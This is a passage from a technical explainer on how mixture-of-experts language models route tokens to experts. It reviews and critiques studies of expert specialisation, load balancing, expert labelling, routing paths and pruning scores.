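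### Checks for a claim about an expert

For a claim such as "this expert processes code", these errors suggest five checks:

1. Compare with the base rate. Report how often the router selects the expert for code and for everything else, along with the share of code in the text.
2. Look at all inputs, including ordinary tokens that the expert processes and tokens that it narrowly misses, and draw them from several collections.
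3. Run a random control. Repeat the analysis with an untrained network, random router directions or random groups of neurons, matched for how often they are active.
4. Intervene. Remove the expert, measure narrow coding tasks and unrelated abilities separately, and compare the damage with that from removing an equally busy expert.
5. Use held-out data. Fix the label and the predicted result before testing them on documents that played no part in choosing the expert.

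## What do trained routers sort their inputs by?

In 2024, three teams counted which experts in trained MoEs ran on which texts. Mixtral's routing hardly varied with a text's topic, OpenMoE's depended mainly on the individual token, and OLMoE's varied with both topic and token.

| Model | Experts per MoE layer | Experts run per token | Average share of tokens per expert | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
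| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | probably started from a dense model |
| OpenMoE-8B/32E | 32 | 2, plus a feed-forward network that always runs | 6.25% | from scratch, 1.1 trillion tokens |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | from scratch, 5 trillion tokens |

### Counting by topic and by token

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) recorded Mixtral's routing at the first, middle and last layers on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of texts. They found no obvious pattern by topic, although they had expected some experts to specialise in fields such as mathematics or biology. The router spread arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers over the experts in very similar proportions. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, probably because its language is so artificial.

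The choices were more regular at the level of syntax. The word "self" in Python programs often went to the same expert, and at the first and last layers the tokens for indentation always did. These examples come from a few text samples, but the team also measured how often two neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert. Random choice would give 12.5%. The rate was about 14% in the first layer and 24% to 28% in the middle layer, depending on the type of text. Since neighbouring tokens are usually different words, the middle layer's choices probably depend on something the words have in common, such as the phrase they belong to.

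*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also found little difference in routing between domains or between programming languages. Routing differed more between natural languages. Simplified and Traditional Chinese both went largely to the same two experts, for example, and Japanese and Korean shared another. The clearest pattern was for single tokens. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts in very different sentences, whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The researchers call this context-independent specialisation.

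Routing by token also explains the small differences in routing between domains. Expert 21 ran more often on code and mathematics, and it received many equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both.

The team also listed each expert's ten most frequent tokens and pointed out that one list had "can", "will" and "would" and another had "have", "has" and "had". This is weaker evidence, because raw counts aren't adjusted for how common each token is overall. For example, the line break is on the lists of experts 0, 21 and 30, and "ed" and "ing" are on both verb lists.

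Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, measured topic and token separately:

domain specialisation = tokens from domain D that select expert E / all tokens from domain D

vocabulary specialisation = occurrences of token x that go to expert E / all occurrences of token x

On the first measure, each expert would score 12.5% if routing were even. Many of OLMoE's experts scored far above or below this on specialised collections, and one expert in the first layer ran on nearly all tokens from arXiv papers. Usage was much more even on a general web crawl.

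The second measure counts only the top-scoring expert for each token, so chance would give 1.6%. One expert in layer 7 scored highest for 95% of occurrences of "Iraq" and 90% of "Singapore". Another scored highest for 78% of occurrences of "daughter" and 70% of "husband". In later layers, the top-scoring expert depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the token it had just read.

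The two measures overlap because domains differ in their vocabulary. Family words are more common in books than in scientific papers, and the expert that received them was among the three most active in its layer on books. But vocabulary alone probably does not explain the arXiv expert's activity. Words like "the" and "of" make up much of any English text, so if the expert ran on nearly every token in papers but on a much smaller share of web text, the router must have routed these words differently in papers than in web text. Comparing the same common words across domains would test this directly.

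### How far the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. When Muennighoff and colleagues applied their domain measure to Mixtral, every expert received close to 25% of tokens in every layer and domain, so the choice of measure does not explain the difference from OLMoE. Xue and colleagues also found context-independent routing in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral.

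Both teams suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a dense model, Mistral 7B, and then training further. Experts that start out identical may never grow very different. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Mixtral also has far fewer experts than OLMoE. Each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens on average, which leaves it less room to specialize narrowly.

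The teams also describe the timing of routing differently, but much of this difference comes from what they measured. Xue and colleagues compared saved copies of OpenMoE 200 billion training tokens apart and found that the experts for a given token hardly changed, even though the training data mix and objective had changed in between. They suggest that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending the token elsewhere increases the error, so training pushes the token back to that expert.

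Muennighoff and colleagues instead checked each occurrence of a token, measuring router saturation, the share of the experts selected for it at an earlier point in training that the finished model also selects. Saturation reached up to 60% after 1% of training and up to 80% after 40%, compared with 12.5% for random routing. So the broad pattern appeared early in both models, but at least a fifth of OLMoE's individual choices still changed later, since the average for a word can stay the same while its separate occurrences move between experts.

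Whether context affects routing depends on the layer and probably on the model. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a text about coding, and recorded the routing in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The experts selected in the two contexts overlapped strongly in the first layer and less in later ones. The researchers attribute OpenMoE's lack of context dependence to insufficient training. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with OLMoE's later layers, where the predicted token mattered more, since a prediction depends on the whole context.

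According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, several newer studies found that a small core of experts takes most of the routing weight in every domain, while some of the other experts specialize in particular domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this core a "standing committee" in *The Illusion of Specialization*. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) examined ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and concluded that domain-specific experts exist.

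These results can both be true. Suppose a layer makes eight selections per token. On any text, five go to the same group of experts, and the other three go to experts that run only in that text's domain. Two domains then share 5/8 of their selections, or about 63%. A measure of overall overlap would make the routing look mostly general, but a search for domain-specific experts would still find several.

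A router's selection of an expert does not show that the expert is important, so *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses causal effects on the model's output to identify domain experts. It distinguishes these from "driver" experts, which strongly influence the output.

Language is perhaps the clearest example of a broad category that routers separate, which is unsurprising because many languages share little vocabulary. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify language-specific experts and use them to improve performance in languages with little training data. Herbst and colleagues argue that most experts perform narrow tasks rather than specialising in topics or tokens, a claim that depends on labelling experts in words.

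### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick approach the question from the router's mathematics. They write the scores for a hidden state h as Ph, where the matrix P has one row for each expert. Their Proposition 1 limits how far apart the scores of two tokens i and j can be:

‖Ph_i − Ph_j‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h_i − h_j)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h_i − h_j)‖

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. On the right, Π is a projection that keeps only the main directions in the hidden states of a sample of text, and I is the identity matrix, so I − Π keeps whatever Π discards. The right side then has three parts:

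- ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions. It is small if the router mostly ignores them.
- ‖Π(h_i − h_j)‖ is the distance between the two hidden states along the main directions.
- ‖P(I − Π)(h_i − h_j)‖ is the effect of all the remaining directions, which is small when the main directions capture nearly all of the difference.

The proof splits h_i − h_j into the part that Π keeps and the part it discards, applies P to both, and uses the triangle inequality. If two hidden states are close along the main directions and the discarded part is small, their scores must also be close.

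Inputs with similar router scores usually go to the same experts. But if the last expert in the top k scores 1.00 and the next one scores 0.99, a tiny change can swap them. When the researchers reran the routers with only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-scoring expert rarely changed, but the sixth-ranked expert changed on more than 40% of tokens.

The proposition also holds for any matrix, including the router of an untrained model, so it does not show that training produced a useful division of work. Routers also line up with the main directions of real text, which is better evidence of training. Shuffling or reversing the tokens of 16 web texts lowered the routers' highest weights, which suggests that this alignment is weaker on text unlike the training data.

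In their abstract, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their plots support only "sufficient". They compared pairs of tokens in five models. Pairs with similar hidden states have similar router scores, but pairs with very different hidden states have scores that range from similar to very different. They found the same pattern when comparing whole texts, and they themselves call the relationship many-to-one.

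We can see why from the small router in the first section's example, which gave the hidden state (1, 2) the scores 0, 2, −1 and 1. If we add a third entry to the hidden state and every expert's router vector has a zero in that position, the hidden states (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) get exactly the same scores, even though they are far apart. Real routers turn thousands of numbers into a few dozen scores, so differences along many directions never affect the scores. Two inputs that share an expert may therefore have little in common.

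Even so, the proposition helps explain differences between domains. For 100 web texts and 100 mathematics texts, the researchers compared each text's average hidden state with its use of experts. Texts with more similar hidden states tended to use experts more similarly, and a web text and a mathematics text tended to have less similar states than two texts from the same collection. A router can therefore separate mathematics from ordinary prose even though nothing in its design represents topics. This doesn't explain what makes two hidden states similar, which is also an unsolved problem for dense models.

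### What load balancing removes

Load balancing changes which similarities the router can use. For Proposition 2, the researchers write each hidden state as

h_i = μ + ξ_i

where μ is a part that all tokens share and ξ_i is the part specific to token i, which averages out to zero. They simplify the load-balancing loss to the squared distance between the experts' average weights and perfectly even weights, 1/E for each of E experts.

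When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. Each expert's weight is then about 1/E plus 1/E times the difference between its score and the average score. Averaging over all tokens removes the specific parts, and the loss becomes approximately

loss ≈ (1/E²) ‖Pμ − mean(Pμ)‖²

where mean(Pμ) is the average of the entries of Pμ, subtracted from each of them. The loss is close to zero only if the shared part adds the same amount to every expert's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds 3, 1, 1 and −1 to the scores of four experts. Every token then leans towards the first. If it adds 1 to all four, it has no influence on the choice, and the specific parts decide.

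In real training, the model also has to learn to predict text, so the researchers expect this effect to be only partial. A standing committee of experts that takes most of the routing weight in every domain would suggest that balancing is far from complete.

They looked for the effect in gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with a load-balancing loss. The hidden states within a text became more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's scores did not, and the router gave little weight to the direction the states shared. Two models that their developers had balanced without such a loss, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, did not show this suppression. However, these two had also been trained with a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states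 also did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

The proposition does offer a good explanation for why the size of the training batch matters. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* cites a finding from *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that models balanced over small micro-batches (the portions a large batch is split into for processing) lose their specialisation and use the same experts for texts on different topics.

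Suppose a router sends each of four topics to its own expert with full confidence. If a batch contains equal amounts of all four topics, traffic is even and the usual load-balancing loss is low. If the batch contains only code, one expert gets every token and the loss is four times as high, even though the router is following the same rule. Balancing over small batches therefore trains the router to ignore topic, because the tokens in each batch share it, while balancing over large and varied batches lets the router use topic to tell tokens apart.

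Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick add that the shared directions change from one small batch to the next, which keeps the router from converging on informative ones. They did not train models to test this explanation.

Balancing within each single text is the extreme case, because it discourages the router from sending a long program mainly to a code expert. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, mostly avoids this. As *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, its router selects the k experts with the highest values of s_i + b_i, where s_i is the usual score and b_i is a bias that changes during training:

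b_i ← b_i + η · sign(n̄ − n_i)

Here n_i is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average over all experts, and η is a small constant. Experts with too many tokens become slightly less likely to run, and those with too few become slightly more likely. The developers kept only a very weak balancing loss, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the expert loads published in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) as one example of clear differences between domains.

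A bias can also even out the traffic without making the router insensitive to the shared direction. If μ always adds 2 to one expert's score, a bias of −2 cancels it and leaves P unchanged. This may be why the models balanced without a loss showed no suppression. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the method, reports better predictions and more even loads than with the usual loss in models of one and three billion parameters. The gain in specialisation therefore need not reduce accuracy.

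Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, also argue that the usual load-balancing loss spreads similar tokens over different experts, so several experts learn the same things. They replaced it with a penalty that pushes the router's vectors for different experts toward right angles to each other, so that similar tokens keep similar scores. In a model with 3.1 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 8.52 to 8.30, and training needed about 36% fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

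Their evidence that the experts became less redundant is weaker. They ran experts on the same tokens and measured the average cosine similarity between the outputs, which fell from 0.024 to 0.003. Both values are close to zero, so by this measure the experts were already nearly unrelated under the usual loss.

### Long solutions and generated text

The studies of domain experts mostly used short benchmark questions, often under 200 tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick instead examined long mathematical solutions. They took solutions written by 60 language models to 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, and recorded which experts each of three MoEs used to process them. They compared experts only within the same MoE, not across the 60 models that wrote the solutions.

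For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. To compare two sets, they divided the number of experts in both by the number in either. For example, two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common overlap by 15/25, or 60%.

Routing overlapped by about 60% both for different models' solutions to the same question and for the same model's solutions to different questions. Changing the model that wrote the solution therefore altered the routing about as much as changing the question. When the same model solved the same question repeatedly, the routing overlapped considerably more, in all layers.

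This is weaker evidence against specialisation than it sounds. All 30 questions are competition mathematics, so changing the question hardly changes the domain. The researchers also varied the author or the question, but never both at once. Solutions that differ in both might overlap much less than 60%, which would show that the question matters.

The 60% figure also means little without a chance level, which depends on how evenly the MoE uses its experts. If half of the experts account for 80% of the selections, two random sets of that size overlap by about 33%. If all experts are selected equally often, 80% of them are needed to account for 80% of the selections, and two random sets of that size overlap by about 67%.

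The second test compared how Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, routed pairs of prompts. Some pairs asked for different concepts in the same style, some for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and some for the solution of a competition problem in different languages. Routing was nearly identical within each pair while the model processed the prompts. Once it began to answer, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the similarity during the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge.

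That is less surprising if the prompts in a pair share most of their words and the answers do not. For example, two requests that differ only in the language of the answer can produce texts with almost no words in common. The test compares only a few kinds of prompt in one model, but it shows that routing on a prompt can be a poor guide to routing during the answer.

The contrast is stronger in gpt-oss-20b. While reading a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, the model routed both to nearly the same experts in its later layers. The routing diverged as it worked on the exam question. The researchers suspect that the last layers were already preparing the fixed opening that begins this model's answers. Removing the formatting that marks the text as a conversation weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, which has no separate reasoning stage, did not show a comparable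 effect.

They also kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the ones used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts, but much more when the text also included an answer. The other 20 experts would have looked dispensable in a routing log of prompts alone.

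## Can an expert's role be put into words?

Token counts show what an expert receives but not what it is for. Three papers from 2026 try to put an expert's role into words, but they disagree about what to describe: an expert with one narrow task, an expert that serves many unrelated features, or the path a token takes through several experts.

### One narrow task per expert

Herbst and colleagues started with single neurons. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX subscripts and loops in program code, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept. They then trained linear probes on six dense models and six MoEs. Each probe could use only the k neurons whose average values differed most between the two halves, with k from 1 to 64. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted examples that are correct) and recall (the share of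 correct examples that the probe accepts):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the MoEs, one neuron often did nearly as well as 64, but in the dense models it usually did much worse than 64. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. The models that run the smallest share of their experts had the cleanest neurons.

The comparison favours MoEs in two ways. First, the researchers took the best expert in any layer for each concept, and OLMoE has about a million expert neurons to search, while OLMo-7B has about 350,000 neurons. Sparser models also tend to have more experts (6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 256 in Mixtral), which may explain part of the trend. Second, the researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, which can leave the examples unbalanced. If 90% of an expert's tokens were verbs, a probe that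 always answered "verb" would have an F1 of 0.95.

Clean neurons would not make a coherent expert anyway. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, and if each responded to a different concept, the expert would respond to a thousand. Herbst and colleagues argue that the router prevents this by sending each expert a related family of inputs. To test whether whole experts can be described, they labelled them as follows:

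1. Take a random sequence of 32 tokens from each document in a large text collection, up to two million tokens.
2. For each expert, find the token in each sequence where the router weight times the length of the expert's output, g_i(x) · ‖E_i(x)‖, is largest. Keep the 40 sequences with the highest peaks.
3. Show 20 of them to a language model, with the three words that the expert's output most promotes at each peak, and ask for a one-sentence label.
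4. Ask a language model which of 20 further sequences fit the label. Ten come from the same 40, and ten are peak sequences of other experts in the layer.

Most of the roughly 1,100 labelled experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3 had an F1 above 0.8. Expert 17 in OLMoE's layer 15, labelled as closing LaTeX brackets, scored 1.0. Another expert supplies the vocabulary of role-playing games. But some labels describe mixtures, such as one OLMoE expert's "video game mechanics, music structures, or academic study components".

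### A random expert for comparison

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without written labels. They grouped the vocabulary into k clusters of related words and compared P, the distribution of an expert's tokens over these clusters, with Q, the average for the layer. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no clusters. The researchers computed it once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the words its output promotes. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scores 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for the words it promotes. A table of which tokens go to which expert would therefore hardly distinguish the LaTeX expert from the others, although its output is distinctive.

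Small samples inflate this measure. Suppose two clusters are equally common and an expert receives four tokens, three of them from the same cluster. The expert scores about 0.05, even though a random draw often gives the same split. To correct for this, the researchers simulated a random expert for each real one, drawing the same number of tokens from the layer's average distribution, and subtracted its expected score from the real expert's.

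This corrects for sample size but is a weak control for the promoted words. Each expert's output passes through its own weights, so even an untrained expert would probably promote some words repeatedly. An untrained copy of the network would be a better comparison. The scores are also much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as a sign of fine-grained tasks. Some increase was inevitable, because splitting a cluster cannot lower the divergence. The low score with 10 clusters (0.049 for the LaTeX expert's promoted words) is better evidence against broad domains.

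### The trigger-target test

A label can fit an expert's inputs without describing its effect. To check whether labels also describe effects, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 experts from three layers of OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test cases for each, using only the expert's label. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

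They then calculated how much each expert's output adds directly to the target's score. Leaving aside a rescaling step, this is the dot product of the expert's weighted output and the vector the model uses to score that word. If the output is (0.5, 1) and the vector for "room" is (2, 1), the expert adds 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 points. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the eight largest.

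On control prompts, which were written for other experts, the router didn't select the expert in 80% of cases. This is roughly what chance would give, since OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts and the average expert is therefore absent from 87.5% of tokens. Ranking among the top eight is also a weak test, because the 56 experts that do not run contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and makes a positive contribution is in the top eight. The informative result is that the router selected the expert on most prompts that fit its label, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

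Herbst and colleagues read each expert's contribution from an ordinary run and removed nothing, so their test is attribution, though they call it causal. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the expert's output, which could be most of the effect of an expert in layer 4. It also can't show whether the model would still predict "room" without the expert, since later layers may compensate, as McGrath and colleagues found. Only an ablation could show that, and Herbst and colleagues recommend ablations before relying on a label.

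### A bundle of unrelated features

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) observes that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. The paper's Domain Specialisation Hypothesis is that the categories sharing an expert are related, like anatomy and diseases, while its Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis is that they are mostly unrelated.

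They give two reasons why training should produce unrelated bundles:

- **Less interference.** As in superposition, features can share neurons more easily if they rarely occur together. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, while anatomy and C++ rarely do. An expert can therefore handle an unrelated pair with less confusion.
- **Load balancing.** Balancing over small batches, which cover few topics, makes the router split each topic among many experts, so each expert ends up with pieces of many topics.

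The researchers did not train MoEs to test either argument. OLMoE's batches contain about four million tokens, enough to cover many topics, so the load-balancing argument would apply to OLMoE only if the load were balanced over smaller portions of each batch. The argument is also stronger against experts specializing in broad domains than in narrow tasks, because a router could split every topic by task, with one expert for closing brackets in all of them.

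To test the hypotheses, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features and looked for the features that lead the router to select each expert. They defined an expert's margin as

m_i = s_i − τ_i

where s_i is its router score and τ_i is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if the margin is positive. In the first section's example, the scores were 0, 2, −1 and 1, and two experts ran. Expert 4 scored 1 and the second-highest of the others scored 0, so its margin was 1. Removing a feature that adds 1.5 to this margin would lower it to −0.5, and the expert would no longer run.

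Rather than remove every feature in turn, they estimated its contribution from the gradient:

c = z_f · (d_f · ∇m_i)

Here z_f is the feature's activation, d_f is its direction in the hidden state, and ∇m_i measures how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. The method averages the positive contributions over tokens where the expert ran and subtracts the average over tokens where it did not. This favours features that matter specifically when the expert runs. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert.

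For each expert, the researchers took the top 20 features, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single coherent domain, they argue, its features would all fall into one cluster. Twenty features placed at random would fall into an average of 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters. The experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

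These averages are strong evidence against one cluster per expert. They are also about a third of the way from the chance level to a single cluster, so the features are somewhat related. But the chance level assumes clusters of equal size, and it would be lower if their sizes were unequal. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a fairer baseline. The count also gives all 20 features equal weight, so an expert that did 90% of its work in one cluster could still occupy eleven clusters.

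### Explaining the bundles

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues built on this idea, describes each expert from its top 45 features. For each feature, the method gives a language model passages where the feature is active, some in which the expert runs and some in which it does not. The model then writes a description listing each separate case it finds. For one expert in gpt-oss-20b, the cases included words for bruises and other injuries, programming and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

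A second language model used the descriptions to predict which new passages contained tokens routed to the expert. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Using a list of the 100 tokens most often routed to each expert instead gave 0.30 and 0.34. In a check on 150 passages, the scoring model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

Grouping the passages by feature seems to account for much of the gain, since descriptions written from whole passages without this grouping scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. This result supports the view that one short label misses many of the inputs the router sends to an expert. It is weaker evidence that those inputs are unrelated, because a longer description would predict almost any complicated set better. Even with grouping, the descriptions are far from complete. In one version of the method, they matched 64% of the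 passages containing tokens routed to the expert, and only 47% of the passages they matched contained such tokens.

### Do the two accounts disagree?

Both teams studied layer 15 of OLMoE, so the difference cannot come only from their choice of model. They chose and tested their examples very differently.

| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages used to write the description | 20 of the expert's 40 highest peaks | passages for 45 features, with and without the expert |
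| Positive test examples | 10 others from the same 40 peaks | 15 new passages with at least one token for the expert |
| Negative test examples | 10 peaks of other experts in the layer | 85 passages where the expert never runs |
| F1 if the scorer always answers yes | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| F1 on OLMoE | mostly above 0.8 | 0.60 |

The balance of positive and negative examples alone changes the scores a lot. If a description leads the scorer to accept 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones, its F1 is 0.80 with 10 of each but 0.55 with 15 positives and 85 negatives. When Lasy and colleagues applied Herbst and colleagues' labelling method to OLMoE and used their own scoring method, the average score was 0.31, and 19% of the experts scored zero. They also used a stricter scorer, so they warn against comparing the absolute scores. Still, the drop from above 0.8 to 0.31 is larger than the drop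 in this example, and the choice of positive examples probably explains much of the rest.

An OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of two million tokens, and the 40 peaks are 0.016% of these. A mixed expert can easily look coherent in such a small sample. Suppose an expert has ten unrelated roles with 25,000 tokens each, and its output strength follows the same bell curve in every role, except that one role's average is one standard deviation higher. That role would supply about 33 of the 40 strongest tokens, or nearly all 40 if its average were two standard deviations higher.

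A label for that role could score well even in the milder case. About eight of the ten positive test examples would fit it, because they come from the same peaks. If none of the negatives fit, the F1 would be 0.89. But the label would describe only 10% of the tokens on which the expert runs, so on a random sample of those tokens it would have a recall of 10% and an F1 of 0.18. The illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT also came from reading only the top examples.

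Real experts may not follow these numbers, but some of Herbst and colleagues' failed labels show mixtures even at the peaks. One OLMoE expert got a label about completing abbreviations because 11 of its 20 examples contained "i.e." The others included the beginnings of "jungle" and "Answers", file paths and web addresses. The label's F1 was 0.46. (All of these might still be one task, that of continuing a word or string after its first characters.)

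The trigger-target test can't detect the problem either, since its prompts come from the label. An expert labeled as closing LaTeX brackets will pass if it does close them, regardless of what else it does.

Peaks do have an advantage over random samples, because an expert may run on a token and barely change the hidden state. Lasy and colleagues count that token as much as one where the expert changes it strongly. Their negative examples also make the scorer's task easier. An expert that ran independently on 12.5% of tokens would be absent from a 32-token window only 1.4% of the time, so a passage without the expert is probably quite unlike its usual inputs. Neither test checks whether a description can distinguish the expert's tokens from similar tokens that the expert doesn't process.

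So the two accounts are partly compatible. The router may select an expert for many unrelated inputs while the expert has a strong effect on only a few of them. Lasy and colleagues have better evidence about selection. Herbst and colleagues have reasonable evidence about what many experts do when their effect is strongest, but not that this is most of what those experts do.

The real disagreement is about whether inputs that look unrelated receive the same treatment. Brackets in mathematics, code and citations could count as three clusters of meaning, although closing them is one task. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs by meaning or by the processing they need. Three measurements would help to decide:

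- **Coverage.** Draw an expert's tokens in proportion to the size of its weighted output, so that strong effects count more but weak ones still count. Then measure how much of the total output falls on tokens that fit the label. A share of 80% would support a narrow task, and 10% would support a bundle.
- **Similarity of processing.** Take two unrelated features of one expert and compare which neurons they activate and which words the outputs promote. If both use the same neurons to the same effect, the expert has one task that the descriptions failed to recognise. If they use separate neurons, it has two.
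- **Selective ablation.** Remove the expert's output only on tokens that fit the label, then only on its other tokens, and measure the loss each time. Use an equally busy expert as the control.

Expert 17 in OLMoE's layer 15 would be a good place to start because its label is specific and both teams have studied that layer.

### The path instead of the expert

If experts are bundles, a combination of experts may be easier to describe than any one of them. Suppose one expert runs on brackets and spice names, and an expert in the next layer runs on brackets and family words. A token routed through both is probably a bracket. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue for this kind of reason in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the natural unit is the path a token takes through the experts, rather than the single expert.

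Their analysis begins with what the router can read. With E experts, the scores depend on at most E directions in the hidden state, which is 32 out of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. A standard matrix factorisation (the singular value decomposition) of the router's weights gives perpendicular directions that span everything the router responds to. If these are the columns of V, each hidden state splits into

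h_read = V Vᵀ h

h_unread = h − h_read

A hidden state can be split into a part that determines the experts' scores and a part that adds zero to every score. The previous section's router gives the third entry zero weight, so the hidden state (1, 2, 50) splits into (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 50). The selected experts still process both parts.

In six MoEs, probes on the read part predicted the current layer's top-scoring expert with about 99% accuracy, as expected, but the next layer's with only about 35%. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer's router sorts tokens by different information. Probes on the unread part predicted the current layer's expert with about 67% accuracy, although this part does not influence the choice. A property can therefore predict routing well without causing it.

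The unread part also carried most of the information about language, token identity and position, especially in the middle layers. The researchers infer that routing there largely ignores these surface features. But the unread part has far more dimensions than the read part, which gives a probe more inputs to use. It would be better to compare the read part with a random subspace of the same dimension.

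Their main illustration traces 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some introduce a list, some separate hours from minutes, and some mark a variable's type in Python. When plotted, the top-scoring experts form visibly different paths for the three uses. The token is always the same, so its identity can't explain the difference. But the surrounding texts differ in almost every other way, and a single layer might separate prose, timestamps and code just as well. Comparing how well one layer's expert and the whole path predict a colon's use would show what the path adds.

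In a broader test, Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert in each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens. Tokens with the same top-scoring expert in all of these layers often had related meanings. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

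Such coherence is less surprising given that nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, so requiring tokens to match in all nine layers is very selective. The researchers' control supports this explanation. They sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using the read part, the unread part or the whole hidden state, and grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. In all three cases, at least 95% of the groups were interpretable.

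Ten tokens from a group based on the read part included 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the unread part and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. Groups based on the unread part mostly contained repetitions of the same word, while those based on the read part contained different words with related meanings or uses. This is the best evidence in the paper that routing reflects something more abstract than the token, although the difference in dimensions could contribute to this result too.

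We also can't infer much about an expert from a coherent path. The path describes a set of tokens, and each expert lies on a vast number of possible paths, so experts can be bundles of different functions even if every path has a clear meaning. The recorded paths leave out three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs on each token in each layer. To find out whether the model needs a token to follow its path, researchers have to route that token to other experts.

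## Do usage counts tell which experts to keep or to train?

If routing patterns show what each expert is for, they should also show which experts a model doesn't need. This matters because experts take up most of a trained MoE's memory. *Not All Experts are Equal* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts hold about 45 of the 47 billion parameters in Mixtral 8x7B. The full model needs two 80-gigabyte graphics processors, but it fits on one if two of the eight experts in every layer are removed.

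Expert pruning deletes whole experts, so it is a form of large-scale ablation. We can use its results to test which statistics about an expert predict how much the model's performance drops without it.

### Ways to score an expert

Researchers run the model on sample texts, score every expert and delete those with the lowest scores. Let X_i be the set of sample tokens on which expert i runs, g_i(x) its router weight and E_i(x) its output. Four possible scores, with all sums over the tokens in X_i, are:

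frequency = |X_i|

summed router weight = Σ g_i(x)

summed output length = Σ ‖E_i(x)‖

average contribution = (1/|X_i|) Σ g_i(x) · ‖E_i(x)‖

A routing log that includes the router weights is enough to compute each expert's frequency and summed router weight. Computing output length and average contribution also requires the experts' outputs. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduced the average contribution as a pruning score called REAP.

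These scores can disagree completely. The three experts below have invented numbers, with the same weight and output length every time they run.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Router weight per token | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
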